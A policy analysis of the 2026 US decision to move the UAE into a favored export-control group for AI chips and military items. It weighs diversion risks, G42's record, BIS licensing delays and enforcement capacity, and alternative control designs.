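Before July 2026, every A:5 country belonged to at least one of the four international export control arrangements, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. Membership was a rough sign that a government coordinated its controls with the United States. For the UAE, BIS relied instead on the country's own trade controls, and its Federal Register notice called the country a regional leader. Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, said the new status recognized the strength of those controls, as Ata (2026) reports in *Major US boost for UAE*. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) adds that the old listing sent a mixed signal because it formally treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

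Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), objected in an August 5 letter that the UAE has not even sought to join any of the arrangements. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department what changes in Emirati conduct had removed the diversion risk.

Both letters contain mistakes. Warren's says STA requires no end-use documentation, but the buyer has to sign a statement about where the goods may go. The House letter describes D:3 and D:4 countries as subject to arms embargoes, but D:5 is the arms-embargo group. Neither mistake weakens the main complaint that BIS has asserted an improvement without documenting it.

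BIS's best reply is that membership in the export control arrangements is an imperfect test. The arrangements coordinate lists of goods and licensing practices, and a government can join without effective customs enforcement. Russia belongs to three of them. A country outside them could have better controls than some members, and BIS already treats Singapore and Taiwan as cooperating governments. But if BIS stops using membership as the test, it needs a replacement that outsiders can check, and it hasn't published one.

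According to Axios (2025), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and a colleague in Congress proposed one such test: no country hosting a Chinese military base should receive advanced American chips. This rule might be too strict or too loose, but a country would know how to meet it.

India joined three of the arrangements before BIS upgraded it in 2018, so the upgrade rewarded something India had already done. The UAE got favored status before joining, so it has one less reason to join.

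Much of the official case for favoring the UAE concerns the war with Iran, which is weak evidence about computer security. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that help against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data center secure. Morgan Lewis notes that the Major Defense Partner designation does not itself authorize any export. The UAE is not the only case of this kind. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) sees growing use of export controls as a foreign policy tool between early 2025 and mid-2026.

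### What the diversion cases show about country labels

Estimates of how many AI chips reach China illegally vary widely, but even the cautious ones are large. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all years through 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. It estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total.

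The low end of Epoch's range has the strongest evidence. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS also extrapolated from known cases, so both estimates may miss the same kinds of smuggling.

The known cases include some very large ones:

- In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years.
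- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes the case.
- In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

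*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on verifying where chips are, describes the two California cases. In both, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

For most of the period these cases cover, an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could receive an H100 with no license required (NLR). Singapore was also in A:6. This supports the critics' claim that a country's standing gives BIS little information about a particular buyer there. It is weaker evidence that licenses would have stopped the trade, because the chips already needed a license for China, and a seller willing to lie about the final destination could also lie on a license application.

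All three cases ran through Southeast Asia, not the Gulf, where BIS did require licenses from November 2023. The licenses may have kept smugglers away from the Gulf, or smugglers may simply have used an easier route while it was open. Few advanced chips were going to the Gulf anyway. The critics' evidence against the UAE mostly concerns other goods. Warren cites the country's long history as a transshipment hub for controlled technology going to China and the Middle East, but her letter gives no figures for AI chips.

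BIS accepted part of the critics' argument when it wrote the UAE rule, under which it approves Emirati companies by name. A newly formed reseller in Abu Dhabi can't buy H100s without a license, but one in Warsaw can, because Poland is in A:5. The objection to country labels therefore applies more strongly to Poland than to the UAE, at least for chips and STA. The relaxed missile and drone limits, however, cover every buyer in the UAE.

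### G42's record

Approving companies by name moves the argument from the country to the companies, and the most disputed one is G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

The most serious allegation comes from the Financial Times, which reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The technology reportedly then helped extend the range of China's PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye, it included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) treats the report as grounds for concern about American technology in the UAE. The account rests on unnamed sources describing intelligence that the public can't examine, and the events predate most of G42's promises to Washington.

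Those promises began in late 2023, when G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. In February 2024 it said it had sold its investments in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. G42's later commitments include the safeguards attached to its November 2025 chip approval and a framework for protecting American AI infrastructure, announced in February 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites that framework.

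In 2025, Commerce Department staff recommended against loosening controls on the UAE, according to a Russian summary of Politico's reporting on News.Mail.ru. They warned that G42 relied on poorly protected systems and used Huawei equipment and services. They also pointed to executives at G42's Emirati partners who had worked for Chinese technology companies, invested in them or done business with them. Senior officials, including Under Secretary Kessler, disregarded the warnings.

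The Huawei warning is hard to reconcile with G42's promise to remove Chinese hardware. G42 may not have finished removing it by 2025, the staff may have relied on old information, or the equipment may have been in a part of the business that the promise didn't cover. An outside audit could settle the question, but the July rule doesn't require one.

The rule also removed a means of enforcing the promises. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that the earlier licenses limited China's remote use of Emirati data centers, and that those limits lapse when no license is required. The November 2026 controls restore some of these limits, but their threshold still allows a Chinese customer to rent several hundred H100s in Abu Dhabi, whereas a license could have banned such rentals.

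Tahnoon's financial ties to President Trump's family have intensified the dispute. Days before the January 2025 inauguration, a company Tahnoon backs bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency firm, reportedly for $500 million. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks estimate that the family received about $187 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest, saying that a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kessler told Congress that he had not discussed export controls on the UAE with the firm or the family.

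BIS has published so little of its reasoning that outsiders have to take its judgment of G42 largely on trust. The payments are a reason to doubt that judgment, but they are not evidence that G42 would divert chips.

### License officers and the time a license takes

One argument for favored status is that BIS has too few people to review everything, so it should stop reviewing low-risk sales. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025. BIS estimates that the UAE move will eliminate roughly 50 applications a year, or about one in 600. In fiscal year 2022, BIS found that a tenth of applications covered sales that already qualified for STA. If that is still true, persuading those exporters to use STA would eliminate about 3,000 a year.

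Officials spend far more time on large chip orders than on most applications, and several agencies argued over the UAE's orders for months. But these large, disputed sales are the ones critics most want BIS to review.

The companies' complaint about speed has better support. Applications took an average of 38 days in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Warren blamed the current leadership for the slowdown in a July 29 letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). But BIS's annual report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office.

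Industry surveys suggest that some companies wait much longer than the average. The US-China Business Council (2026) found companies with applications pending for one to two years. Only 30 percent of its respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for the other agencies that handle export controls. The respondents do business in China, where BIS is strictest, so their experiences are probably worse than other exporters'.

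The law gives BIS 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the steps. BIS has nine days for a first look and may then send the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a second one. The clock stops in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

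Exporters can still face this process when they sell to a country in a favorable group. Licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, all in A:5, took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports this average from figures collected by the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Intel and AMD. Companies still needed licenses for some sales to these countries, or chose to apply for them.

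### Inspectors and the checks they make

Removing a license requirement saves work for license officers, but it leaves more of the burden on the agents who investigate after the goods have shipped. BIS is short of those agents. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his July 14 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler said enforcement resources were "spread too thin". That was four days after the UAE rule took effect. He asked Congress for these increases:

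| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them. If there were about 25 such officers that year, each made roughly 65 checks, or more than one a week, while also handling other work.

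Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, about one for every 560 applications BIS processed. Critics who want to keep licenses often describe them as a review of the buyer, but in practice that review relies almost entirely on documents and whatever US intelligence agencies know. The review still has some value, because the government can refuse a sale on the basis of a document.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has found deeper problems. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its workload had grown substantially. GAO's *Export Controls*, a study of firearms exports, reports that staffing gaps, limited training and potentially conflicting duties hampered checks abroad. The same small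 corps of officers also covers AI chips.

BIS answers that it now deters violations better. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and BIS has since imposed another $252 million on Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. Large fines probably make big public companies more careful, but they are less of a threat to a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name, and such a reseller is the more likely culprit in a diversion case.

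Where no license is required, BIS also relies heavily on its Entity List to alert honest exporters to bad buyers. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 and 142 in 2025. Warren wrote that, as of late July 2026, it had added none since the previous October, and she cited a Reuters report that officials had held back from listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. A German company that ought to be on the list but isn't can buy H100s without a license. The freeze therefore weakens controls in A:5 countries more than in countries where BIS sees each application.

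Republicans have pressed BIS on enforcement too. Legis1 (2026) reports that at the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga challenged Kessler over guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep chips they had obtained through loopholes or smuggling. According to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026), Kim, also a Republican, raised the risk that Chinese companies would get American-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries. Members of both parties have questioned whether BIS can police the exports it permits, but objections to the UAE upgrade itself have come mainly from Democrats.

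### American suppliers and Emirati investment

The Trump administration also argues that a country that buys American chips will not build on Chinese ones. When the UAE signed its AI agreement in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a milestone toward American "AI dominance", and the White House said the UAE had promised strict measures against diversion, according to The Cipher Brief. That July, an executive order set up a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.

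Some argue that Abu Dhabi will turn to Huawei if the supply of American chips becomes unreliable. Epoch's figures give a reason to doubt that this threat was very strong. If smuggled American chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025, Chinese companies were struggling to meet demand at home and would have had few chips to export. This may change as Chinese production grows, and a buyer planning data centers for the 2030s would take that into account.

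Buying from American suppliers can also tie a country to the United States even without favored status. G42 was buying American chips under license, and waiting for them, before July 2026. Georgia Adamson warned the administration in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025) to be wary of Emirati efforts to get more chips. Just Security objects more specifically that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for the upgrade and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia.

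The investment argument has a similar weakness. The UAE has announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 only after pressing the UAE to act on its pledges. If so, the licenses gave Washington its leverage. BIS kept some of that leverage by making G42's approval expire in April 2027, but the approvals for the UAE government and the American companies have no end date.

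Returns in the Gulf may also be lower than investors expect. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States. Just Security's researchers calculated that a data center in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10 percent higher costs for everything except the computers, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost. When they wrote in July, Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March.

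Another security argument concerns physical attack. Export licensing deals with the risk that chips end up with the wrong user, but it does little to protect them from missiles. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened the Abu Dhabi campus where many of the chips are going.

The upgrade also affects Emirati investment in American technology companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such deals for security risks, and some require a filing if the company's technology would need an export license for the investor's country. Most license exceptions don't remove this requirement, but STA is one of three that can. Morgan Lewis concludes that the UAE government may now be able to skip some mandatory filings. G42 can't, because BIS did not approve it for STA.

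### Whether BIS can take the status back

BIS can legally reverse an upgrade overnight, but it has seldom used that power against close partners. All 36 countries that got the wide version of STA in 2011 still have it, and BIS has only added to the list. Perhaps none of them deserved to lose the status. But withdrawing it would also insult an ally and disrupt companies that had planned around it, so a threat to do so is hard to make credible.

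Russia and Yemen lost favorable listings in 2020, and Hong Kong lost its place in the narrower STA group. Relations with Russia were already poor and China's control over Hong Kong was tightening, so these cases are weak evidence of how the US would treat a friendly government whose enforcement weakens.

Just Security expects the UAE's status to be less secure than that, and suggests the country could lose it if leadership changes in Washington. That would be awkward for both sides of the argument. A future administration could undo the upgrade, but chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there, and the US government couldn't recover any models a Chinese user had already trained on them. It could still require licenses for resale, new chips and some software, which matters to a data center that replaces its processors every few years.

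Other governments will ask for the same treatment. Just Security names Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for comparable partners. Each upgrade would make it harder for BIS to refuse the next, especially since the agency has no published test to cite.

### Licenses, company lists and caps compared

BIS has used or proposed several ways of controlling chip sales to friendly countries, and they differ in how much the government learns and how much it can prevent:

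| Design | What the government learns before shipment | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| No license required, as in Germany | The exporter's electronic filing, if the goods leave from the United States | Sales to buyers or uses it has already restricted |
| STA | The same filing, with a code showing the use of STA | The same, and it can demand the buyer's signed statement later |
| Individual license | The item, quantity, parties and planned use | Any sale, and it can attach conditions to those it approves |
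| Approved-company list, as in the UAE | The company's record, once, and then only the filings | Sales to unlisted companies, and future sales to any it removes |
| AI Diffusion Rule caps | License applications and running totals for each country | Purchases above the cap, whoever the buyer is |

The government learns less from the filings than readers may infer from the table, because no American export filing exists for a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Poland. The only evidence of that shipment may be supplier records and customs data from other governments.

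Individual licenses give the government the most control over a single sale, but they restrict exports only if the administration is willing to refuse applications. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal year 2023. Its current leadership accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List. Critics of the current leadership can point to the roughly $10 billion of licenses it has approved for H200 chips going to China, although Kessler said very few of the chips had shipped by July 2026.

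Congress has considered taking some of that discretion away. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would require licenses for certain chips and let Congress block a license by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would limit the President's ability to position the United States against China. Another Republican, Michael McCaul, sponsored a bill to set a "presumption of denial" for sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the Senate, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement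 Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

Approved-company lists rely on a single review of each company. After that, BIS learns of a change in the company's ownership or customers only if someone tells it or an inspector visits, so the quality of the first review matters a great deal. National Law Review notes that BIS has given Emirati companies no guidance on what an application must contain, beyond a general section on advisory opinions that wasn't written for this purpose.

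Congress also gets less information when a list replaces license applications. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, a recent law requires BIS to report every year on its end-use checks and on license applications involving companies on the Entity List and a related military list. Sales to G42 involve no license applications, so that part of the report doesn't cover them.

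Quantity caps limit the damage if BIS has misjudged a buyer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the January 2025 rule controlled how many chips buyers could have, where they could install them and how they had to secure them, as well as who could import them. For most countries outside the favored list, the ordinary cap on licensed chips was 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In November 2025, a single BIS approval allowed one company, G42, to buy 35,000 GB300s, which come to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice that cap.

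The caps would have forced the government to decide openly how much computing power it wanted in each country. They would also have treated honest and dishonest buyers alike. A well-run hospital network would have been refused chips if a careless cloud company had used up the country's share. In its annual report, BIS calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated partners. Since BIS never enforced it, there's no record of how much smuggling it would have prevented or how many sales American companies would have lost.

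Under all of these designs, the government can learn where a chip is a year after delivery only by sending an inspector, and there are very few inspectors. *5G CATS* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* respond to this problem by exploring ways to check on chips after export. By December 2025, Nvidia had built technology for locating its chips, and in March 2026 a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. If these checks prove reliable, BIS could verify that an approved company still has its chips without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi, though it would need other evidence of who was using them.
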